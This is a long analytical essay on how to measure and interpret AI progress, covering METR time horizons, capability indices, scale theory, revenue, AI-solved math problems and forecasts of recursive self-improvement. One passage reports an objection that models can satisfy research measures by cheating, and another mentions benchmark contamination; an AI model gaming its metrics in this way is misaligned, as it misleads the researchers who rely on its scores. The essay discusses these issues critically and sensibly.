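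Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. If the original code took 100 seconds to run, Opus 4 cut that to about 33 and Mythos Preview to about 2. The later model could be described as 17 times better or as saving another 31 seconds. The order of the results is more reliable than either description. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, which Opus 4 fell short of and Mythos Preview far exceeded.

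Anthropic also let a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents designed every experiment, but they spent 800 hours in total, roughly ten times what two people work in a week. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

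Progress limited to tasks that a program can check would explain all three results without coincidence. Newsroom America describes how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. CORE-Bench, the speed test and the safety project also have scores that a program can check. The case for general progress therefore depends heavily on evidence about judgement.

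Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research, using real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. From each session, it picked a moment when the researcher took a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Over 129 such moments, Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

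The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 25 percentage points, though a paired comparison might narrow it because both models faced the same moments. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do.

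Anthropic's check on the judge shows how much that choice matters. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't simply favour Claude. But suppose a model won 64% of the moments where the researcher was going wrong and 20% of those where the researcher's move was strong. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, the model would win more than half overall only if researchers were going wrong at least 68% of the time. Hindsight probably widened the gap between the two win rates too, since the judge had information about which of the researchers' choices had worked out.

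Anthropic relies on the trend rather than the level, and calls it an early signal. But it gives only one figure for the 127 strong moments, so readers can't tell whether models are improving there too. It also reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in six months, but a Claude model judged those sessions too. Newsroom America reported that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, which is some evidence the other way. Anthropic's evidence on judgement matters more for the broad account than the rest of its evidence, and is the least certain.

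### Revenue

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calls revenue the hardest measure to game, because customers who pay more for AI are probably getting more use out of it. Revenue also doesn't depend on an answer key or an AI judge. Price can differ from value, but Todd expects prices to be too low, if anything, because open-weight models compete for the same customers.

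In Todd's figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. The total can accelerate like this even if no company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 90 and Anthropic with 10, and they grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

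Todd sees this problem and asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the revenue. Its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubts that this could last, because there isn't enough computing power to serve so many customers. The rental price of AI chips also rose by 30% in four months, after usually falling by about 30% a year. More useful AI could explain the rise, but so could a shortage of chips. Todd concludes that it is too early to tell whether there has been an acceleration.

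Revenue can also keep rising after the models stop improving, because customers keep finding new uses for existing ones. Anthropic expects today's models to bring major changes even if capabilities advanced no further. Rising sales are therefore good evidence that the models are useful but much weaker evidence that they are still improving quickly.

### Problems that nobody had solved

When an AI system solves an open problem, the result can't come from leaked answers, because nobody had the answer. Two results from November 2026 concern linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses, under limits that are all simple sums. The possible plans form a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The simplex method, a standard way to find that corner, moves along the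 edges from corner to corner.

Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that on a shape with n sides in d dimensions, n − d edges are always enough to connect any two corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it needed only 5% more edges. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this left open whether the number of edges always stays below some polynomial in n and d. On 24 November OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof, and Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified it. The number of edges needed can grow faster than any polynomial, so a simplex method that only visits corners can't be efficient in every case.

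OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps it needs doesn't depend on how many digits the problem's numbers have. Earlier efficient methods could need more steps when the numbers had more digits.

Several of the usual reasons for discounting AI results don't apply here. Lean checks proofs strictly, and the model couldn't have copied the prevailing opinion on the Hirsch question, since most researchers wouldn't have bet either way, according to Huiberts. But OpenAI chose what to publish. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that the company didn't disclose how much computing time the work took, what it asked the model to do or how far its researchers steered it. The number of failures matters too. If a model has solved 100 open problems, that shows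 AI can solve such problems, but to judge whether it usually can, a reader would need to know whether it tried 200 or 20,000.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) offers a small sample of problems that OpenAI didn't choose. Kalai, a mathematician, ran two Polymath projects, which are open online collaborations on a single problem. The first, in 2010, was on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the second, in 2015 and 2016, was on the sunflower conjecture, about a pattern that has to appear in any large enough collection of small sets. Neither project succeeded, but OpenAI's November papers settled both questions. Two out of two is impressive, though mathematicians whose problems are still open have less reason to write about them. A fairer count would measure what share of the problems on lists from before 2025 AI has solved.

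Mathematics is also unrepresentative of intellectual work. Few jobs have anything like Lean to confirm a correct answer, and a famous result may have little practical use. Huiberts says the smallest shape from the Hirsch disproof has a dimension of 10 to the power 10¹⁹. Simplex programs used in practice rely on tricks that the theory leaves out, and Huiberts had already helped prove that one of these tricks makes the method run in polynomial time.

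*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes a different objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees hardly any sign so far that AI can pose important questions or open up deep new areas of mathematics. Patel, a podcaster, replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good answer to anyone who thought hard problems required it, but it doesn't show that AI can do work that consists mostly of choosing the question.

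### What the trend says about speed

Even if all these measures correctly show that AI is improving, they may be little help in working out how fast it is improving or where the improvement will end. A child's height, shoe size and vocabulary all increase together, but nobody could work out from that how tall the child will be at twenty.

People who hold this view estimate the speed of progress mainly from METR's time horizons. These horizons used to double every seven months and now double about every four, which Anthropic takes as a sign that progress is accelerating. Epoch AI also found acceleration in several metrics, though it may not be general. Anthropic acknowledges that the curves could flatten, but considers this unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same path so far.

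Nguyen and Fithian show that multiplying the horizon by a given factor isn't always equally hard. They found that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In Anthropic's example, the horizon rose from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later. Most of that rise fell within the easy range, so that year's progress was probably less remarkable than it looks. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the later rise, from an hour to more than a working day, because it was outside that range.

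Two measures can also both rise but at very different speeds. According to Naam, OpenAI's estimate of its models' horizon on real work inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend. For the start of September, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

A prediction tests the claim that progress is fast only if slower progress would make the prediction false. Anthropic wrote in June that AI could manage tasks of several days in 2026 and of several weeks in 2027. The first prediction has come true at 50% success, since METR's estimate of 27 hours is more than three working days, but it wasn't demanding, because METR had already put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The second isn't demanding either, because it could come true even if growth slowed to about half its present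 rate. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 350 hours at the end of 2027, or two months of full-time work. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would still be about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks.

Todd made a riskier estimate from Anthropic's own capability index, which suggested a horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview, well above the maximum that Kinniment and colleagues found in November. The models and tasks differ, but Todd's estimate was probably too high.

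### From the same trends to different dates

Some holders of this view expect progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of AI research. Cotra starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. Part of this progress comes from more computing power, so if AI caused the doubling, the search for better algorithms must be going two to three times as fast. That search depends about equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In a Cobb–Douglas formula with equal shares, researchers' work must then have sped up by the square of this, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

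If this acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI that is better than people at everything, within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from the same METR assessment, although the assessment's interval for the change in pace runs from 1.3 to 3. In May, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a longer timeline, predicting a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

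Patel came to this view only recently. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Mathematicians want to understand new concepts, whereas AI companies mostly want whatever makes training work better, which they can measure. Patiently trying many known ideas should therefore help more in AI research than in mathematics.

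In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that narrow skill at AI research would lead to better learning methods, which would then improve models' other skills. This argument doesn't require AI to be good at everything already, and Patel accepts that models are still worse than people at almost everything. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is in defining a measure that a model can't satisfy by cheating. Patel suggested several, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These would catch some kinds of cheating, but it is uncertain whether models that improved on them would also get better at work such as video editing, which Patel says GPT-6 can't do.

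Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also expects rapid progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on the Steam store by the following year, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. The other guest, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put that chance above 50%. Moving from 20% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, a fairly small gap for forecasts that sound so different.

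Erdil attributes most of the disagreement to a feedback loop in software. With a fixed stock of computing power, better AI would find more efficient methods, which would give still better AI, and so on. The question is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and that each doubling lets AI do research twice as fast. The result then depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the last:

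| | 1.5 times as much work | 2.5 times as much work |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Third doubling | 3.4 months | 9.4 months |
| Fourth doubling | 2.5 months | 11.7 months |

Every measure would rise in both cases, and after the first six months nobody could tell the two cases apart. Mowshowitz points out that METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which favours the case in the first column. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Erdil thinks the available evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in a long feedback loop. Timing two or three successive doublings at a fixed level of computing power would be a more direct test than adding more benchmarks.

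## The view that the measures have no reliable scale

Some sceptics think nobody has shown that every doubling of a time horizon is the same amount of progress, as forecasts based on time horizons usually assume. They accept that newer models are better than older ones and that the tests mostly rank them correctly. But they argue that no measure of AI has units that mean the same thing along the whole scale, so a trend that looks exponential, accelerating or slowing may reflect the scale more than how the models are changing.

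### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Suppose three runners start a race at 10:00 and finish at 10:20, 10:25 and 10:40. Their finishing order is an ordinal scale, which shows who was faster but not by how much. The clock times form an interval scale, on which differences can be compared. The gap between the second and third runners, 15 minutes, is three times the gap between the first and second, but dividing 10:40 by 10:20 would be meaningless. The running times of 20, 25 and 40 minutes form a ratio scale because zero means no time at all, so we can say that the last runner took twice as long as the first.

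The claim that AI progress is speeding up compares one gain with the next, so it needs at least an interval scale. "Twice as capable" needs a ratio scale. If a measure is only ordinal, any transformation that keeps the models in order is as legitimate as any other. Here are three invented models, released a year apart, on three such versions of one measure:

| Version of the measure | First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent trend |
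|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 20 | 40 | Accelerating |
| Logarithm of the score (base 2) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | Steady |
| 1 − 1/score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.975 | Slowing |

Benchmark scores are on a ratio scale only as counts of correct answers. A pupil who gets six questions right has 50% more right answers than one who gets four, but isn't therefore 50% better at mathematics. A score that is only loosely related to what people care about can still give the right order, and the pupil with six is probably the better mathematician. The relation would have to be almost exact for the score to give the size of the difference as well. Similarly, faster footballers tend to be better footballers, but their sprint times can't be used to calculate how much better.

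### Where the capability index gets its units

The Epoch Capabilities Index looks like an interval scale, but the S-curve in its formula determines the size of its units. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% and a rise from 88% to 98% each count as two units. No fact about AI makes these two improvements equal. Another S-curve that statisticians often use, based on the normal distribution, can fit such data about as well but would make the second rise about a fifth smaller than the first.

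The choice of curve hardly changes the overall pattern. Across models, the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with plain rank order, so a chart of ranks would look much the same. That isn't very reassuring, because ranks are a poor measure of speed. A large improvement adds one place to the ranking if a company releases it all at once, but a hundred places if the company releases it in a hundred small steps.

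A more serious assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. If progress slows but new benchmarks are better at separating models of similar ability, scores could keep climbing at the old rate. The index can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks a higher discrimination, but only if the curves share a shape. Without that assumption, the data show little more than the order of the models.

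The worry is realistic because people design benchmarks around what current models can almost do. The index also has little data. It uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks, while a human ability test may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers.

### One picture on two axes

A chart of the capability index shows a nearly straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while a chart of time horizons in hours shows a curve that gets steeper and steeper. The sceptics argue that both charts show the same trend on different vertical scales. The two formulas match if capability is read as the logarithm of the horizon, so the horizon grows roughly exponentially with capability. Plotted on a logarithmic axis, the horizons also form a nearly straight line, with a steeper stretch from 2024.

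The raw score, the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, gives a similar line. About 6 percentage points of raw score correspond to one doubling of the horizon. On METR's earlier task set, GPT-5 completed about 70% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice as long. A reader who saw only the raw scores would have thought the improvement was modest.

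*How to game the METR plot* reconstructs METR's trend from each model's overall accuracy, without information about which tasks the model completed. It suggests that METR's S-curve made an exponential trend almost inevitable. A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replaced the S-curve with a straight line and still got an exponential trend. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time and raw scores rising at a roughly constant rate.

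The first of these facts largely explains the 6 points. METR's tasks take people from about a second to about 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across these doublings, each would contain 6% of them, and a model that mastered one more doubling would gain 6 points. On a test that covered only the four doublings from one hour to 16, the same improvement would add 25 points. The points gained per doubling therefore depend on the choice of tasks. The horizon adjusts for this, which is a good reason to prefer it to the raw score.

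Hours may not be the right unit, because human working time may rise exponentially as a task gets harder for the person doing it. Psychologists often model response times this way, so that a harder question or a less able person multiplies the time needed instead of adding a fixed amount. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors on the same software issues, but few people would call them 5 to 18 times as able. If working time does rise exponentially with difficulty, an exponentially growing time horizon means that ability is improving steadily.

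One can also argue the reverse. Large tasks consist of smaller ones, as when building a website involves building several pages, each with several smaller jobs. If each step up in difficulty means several times as many parts, working time grows exponentially because there is that much more to do. Hours would then be the real quantity, and the steps would only seem equal. The results fit both accounts equally well, so more data of the same kind wouldn't decide between them.

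### Taking the horizon literally

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability on an interval scale, the 426 minutes gained in one update would be a larger advance than all the progress in computing and AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Counting doublings gives a more plausible comparison. GPT-2 could do tasks of about two seconds, so Opus 4.5 is 13 doublings ahead of GPT-2, while Opus 4.6 is only 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5.

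The usual caveats don't remove the difficulty, because multiplying every horizon by the same number can't change which of two gains is larger. If every horizon were a tenth as long on messy real work, the two models would have horizons of 29 and 72 minutes, and the last update would still be the larger advance.

The example does depend on a very uncertain estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. At 80% success, the update was only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But similar examples will keep appearing as long as growth is exponential, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

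A quantity that doubles every year grows as much in the latest year as in all earlier years together. Whether this is absurd depends on the quantity. It makes sense for savings, because the last pound buys as much as the first. Hours of work are partly like this, since employers pay by the hour. But task lengths don't add up as money does. METR explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. A model with twice the time horizon can therefore do something harder than two tasks of the old length, but nobody knows how much harder.

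The horizon can even rank a better model below a worse one. Editing METR's data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. One curve has to fit both the short and the long tasks, and without failures on the short ones it becomes steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Thomas Kwa's January note for METR (2026) on the limits of time horizons describes a related effect, in which better results on tasks that a model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon. These effects matter little when models are far apart, but they are another reason to ignore small differences.

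### How scoring can create a jump

A scoring rule can also turn gradual improvement into a sudden leap. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with the same chance of success, and the model gets credit only if every step is right. Its success rate on the task is the success rate per step raised to the tenth power:

| Success per step | Success on the ten-step task | Number of steps the model gets through half the time |
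|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 95% | 138 |

From the first row to the third, success per step rises by less than a quarter, while success on the whole task rises eightfold. Someone who saw only the ten-step results might think the model had acquired a new ability.

This argument became well known in 2023, when Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo published *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", tasks at which small language models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer and his colleagues argued that the scoring rules had produced many of these jumps. In arithmetic, for example, a model got credit only if the whole answer was right. When they counted how many changes would correct the answer, the GPT-3 models they tested improved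 smoothly with size. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave all-or-nothing credit. Schaeffer's team also produced sudden jumps in image-processing models just by scoring them more harshly.

Later work showed that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and other colleagues, 2024) found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability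 a model gives to the particular wrong answers on offer, which is harder to predict than the model's general skill with text.

A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter in practice. If one wrong digit sends a payment to the wrong account, getting the other digits right doesn't help. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo warn against inferring a sudden change inside the model from such a jump, but their argument is not a reason to expect gradual effects on users.

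The last column of the table applies the same arithmetic to time horizons. When the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success doubles. Toby Ord analysed METR's results this way, assuming a constant chance of a fatal error for each minute the task would take a human. METR's David Rein agreed in the AXRP interview that this assumption predicts success fairly well, though METR found its own S-curve fits better. If Ord's assumption holds, exponential growth in the time horizon means that models halve their error rate at regular intervals. That is impressive progress, but a chart of success per step would show it as a line flattening out just below 100%.

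### Unrealistic tasks and human timings

All these arguments would apply even if METR had perfect data. A separate criticism is that the data are bad. In *Against the METR graph*, published by the news site Transformer, Witkin argues that the time-horizon chart supports no meaningful conclusion because the tasks are unrealistic and the human timings are unreliable.

METR had described how its tasks differ from real work, but Witkin complains that it gave this too little prominence. In the original paper, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks that result should have been the headline. Models may also have memorised some answers. Witkin checked 35 of the groups into which METR sorts its longer tasks and found that 11 had published solutions and another 10 had published questions.

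METR's timings for the 97 tasks between the shortest and the hardest come from only 286 successful attempts, about three per task, mostly by people recruited through its staff's contacts. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus for success and a larger one for the fastest person. Someone earning $75 an hour on a task with an average time of four hours would, by Witkin's account, get a $150 bonus for succeeding and another $300 for being the fastest. Finishing an hour sooner would cost that person $75 in wages, so they would come out ahead on average only if it raised their chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points, or if they could start another paid task straight away.

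METR didn't comment before the article appeared, but Kwa's note for METR answers critics in general. Kwa concedes that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed. Kwa also concedes that tests marked by a program tend to overestimate performance on real work, because companies can train their models on any task that a program can mark. Avoiding this requires tests more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which are hard to make. Kwa still defends the growth rate, arguing that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length and that timing errors would have to be enormous to produce a trend over such a range.

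Witkin replies that the errors may not be the same at every length. Experts might save little time on short tasks and a great deal on long ones, in which case METR has overestimated long tasks more than short ones and the true growth is slower. This is a good objection, and its effect can be estimated. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks are overestimated five times as much as the shortest, and the error grows steadily in between, there are only 11 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months becomes eight and a half. If they are overestimated 18 times as much, which matches the largest gap METR found between contractors and maintainers, the doubling time becomes about ten months.

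Estimates of recent growth are less secure. If the whole fivefold error arose between one-hour and 25-hour tasks, a measured 25-fold rise in the horizon would really be fivefold, and the true doubling time would be twice METR's estimate. Kwa reports a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that METR had no human timings for most of the longer tasks and so could have misjudged the acceleration in 2025.

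Some errors have the opposite effect. METR watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This inflates the measured length of short tasks in particular, so correcting it would make growth look faster. METR also ignored people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28–47%.

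Witkin also objects that METR calculated its confidence intervals as if the human times were exact, and he expects the uncertainty about those times to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the confidence intervals for the horizons became only 14% wider. But that calculation covers only random variation between people and doesn't account for any bias in how METR chose those people.

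Replying to readers on Transformer's website, Witkin said that the chart should not change anyone's mind at all, while accepting that AI is getting better at software engineering. This seems to go too far, because the measured horizon rose almost 9,000-fold between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, and none of the errors Witkin describes is anywhere near that large. The criticism is much stronger against precise horizon estimates and claims of a recent acceleration.

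### What METR's trend means on this view

Someone who doubts that the measures have a reliable scale can still accept all of METR's measurements. The rise from one hour to 27 hours shows that the latest models complete tasks on which earlier ones usually failed. METR fits an exponential because it matched the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But the exponential describes growth in hours, which is compatible with steady, accelerating or slowing growth in ability.

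The shorter doubling time since 2024 is harder for the sceptics to explain. A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, but a change in the growth rate still appears as a bend. The sceptics therefore have to attribute the bend to the tests, and they suspect that new tests of reasoning caused it in both the index and the horizon. Some independent evidence suggests that an apparent acceleration can depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196. However, the confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could account for the drop.

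The choice of scale strongly affects forecasts. An AI that could do every task a human can would have an infinite horizon, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Nobody knows when this would begin or how strong it would be. According to Kwa, changing this one assumption in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moves the date of the first fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050. The measurements so far provide little evidence about which value is right.

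### What the measures can still do

Many decisions need only a ranking of the models. A buyer wants the best model for the price, and a regulator may want to know whether any model can carry out a particular attack. Rough comparisons of the amount of progress can also be meaningful without a proper scale. Most people would agree that the gap between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 is larger than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, just as they would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is.

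Time horizons also have an advantage over the index because they are measured in working time, which has a true zero and a unit that managers understand. Rein told AXRP that METR tried to factor out how much expertise a task requires, because models can already answer questions that few people can and yet fail at simple errands. Horizons are meant to measure something closer to the ability to keep a long piece of work on track. Readers who treat them as a measure of that ability on software tasks avoid much of the dispute about general capability.

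Even so, a horizon of an hour has limited practical meaning. Kwa's note puts the horizon for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, and Kwa doesn't know why. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double how much work can be automated. A person may have to step in half as often, but will probably need longer each time because the model fails in more complicated ways.

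The most hopeful reply is that people can come to trust a scale gradually, as they did with temperature scales. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes the circular problem scientists faced. To mark a scale on a thermometer, they needed something that was always at the same temperature, but they couldn't identify such a thing without a thermometer. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, recounts some early proposals, such as the hottest day of summer. Boiling water was better, but its temperature also varied, and one old thermometer has separate marks for mild and vehement boiling. The temperature of steam turned out to be much steadier.

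Scientists also had to find out whether the degrees between the fixed points were equal. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other, without relying on any theory of heat. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely. These results ruled out mercury as the standard and gave people a reason to trust air thermometers more, though they didn't prove that air expanded evenly.

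AI researchers have started running similar tests. Nguyen and Fithian found an uneven relation between human time and difficulty, which predicted results they had held back better than METR's straight line did. This is a good reason to use their scale to predict which tasks a model will complete, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability.

METR's trend has done moderately well at forecasting. Doubling every seven months from 59 minutes in March 2025 would have given about 7 hours by November 2026. The four-month doubling time that Rein described to AXRP for models from 2024 onwards would have given about 31 hours. The measured figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the second forecast, although METR obtained it on different tasks. Such forecasts test whether the trend continues, but they can't show that its units are equal, because the same forecast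 stated in doublings would have been just as accurate.

Thermometers had advantages that AI tests lack. Water provided two convenient reference points, and different liquids expanded in nearly the same way, whereas AI measures differ in the basic shape of their trends. AI companies also train their models on tasks like the ones in the tests, which changes the relation between a score and the ability behind it. A test like Regnault's is still possible. Two teams could build separate task sets, have different people time them, and give both sets to the same series of models. If the second improvement in the series were twice the size of the first on one set and half the size on the other, at least one of the scales would be wrong.

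## The view that effects outside tests should decide

Even if two sets of tasks gave the same measurement of every improvement, they wouldn't show how the improvements affect people. Some researchers therefore give most weight to what happens when people use AI, such as how long their work takes, how much they produce and whether they keep their jobs. They treat a test score as a forecast of these effects and trust it only as far as such forecasts have come true. One prominent forecast failed in 2025, when experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it, even though test scores were rising quickly.

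### Capability, application and diffusion

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because several slow steps separate a better model from a changed society.

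They use "invention" for the development of new methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for the development of products that use them. "Adoption" is the decision to use a product, and "diffusion" is its spread through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the sequence with software. Language models came first, then code editors built on them, and then individuals used the editors to make simple apps. The last stage would be "adaptation", when people change how they do things to suit the technology, for instance by having software made for each person.

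Each step between a better model and its effects outside tests can only go so fast. Companies have to turn the model into a product that works, users have to learn it, and organisations and laws may have to change, which can take a very long time. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks. Most tests measure only the model, so a large gain in the score may change nothing outside the test if a later step is the obstacle. For example, a model that prescribes drugs well is of little use to a hospital that can't legally let software prescribe them.

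Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. They therefore argue in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. In the terms used earlier, they think either event has a likelihood ratio close to 1. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and some readers moved towards their view, Narayanan and Kapoor told those readers that they had misunderstood it.

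People who hold this view accept that it could be refuted, though not by the release of a new model alone. They think AI needs certain levels of capability to have large effects, but that these levels are not always enough. They say their claims about other obstacles will be tested much more severely once AI reaches those levels. If AI then transformed a cautious, regulated profession within two or three years, they would be wrong.

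### How they read the time-horizon trend

Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute that AI is improving quickly at the kind of work METR mostly tests. Newsroom America reported that when METR published its November results, Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this reading, METR's 27-hour horizon measures progress on tasks with checkable answers and can't be used to predict when AI will automate open-ended work.

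In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) adds that employers need reliability as well as capability. The keynote reports work by Narayanan's team, which measured whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes in their surroundings, know when they have failed, and fail in ways that people can repair. For models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A buyer therefore can't infer one from the other, though the figures don't establish that reliability is improving more slowly in any absolute sense, because the two scales have no common unit.

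Kapoor's team also tested AI directly on open-ended research, using a method it calls shadow evaluation. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), whose title means "Forget it, AI can't do your research for you yet", describes the method. The team took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the question behind each. The agent had six days and $3,000 of computing credit per paper. The people who wrote the papers, who had thought about the problems for months, then judged the results.

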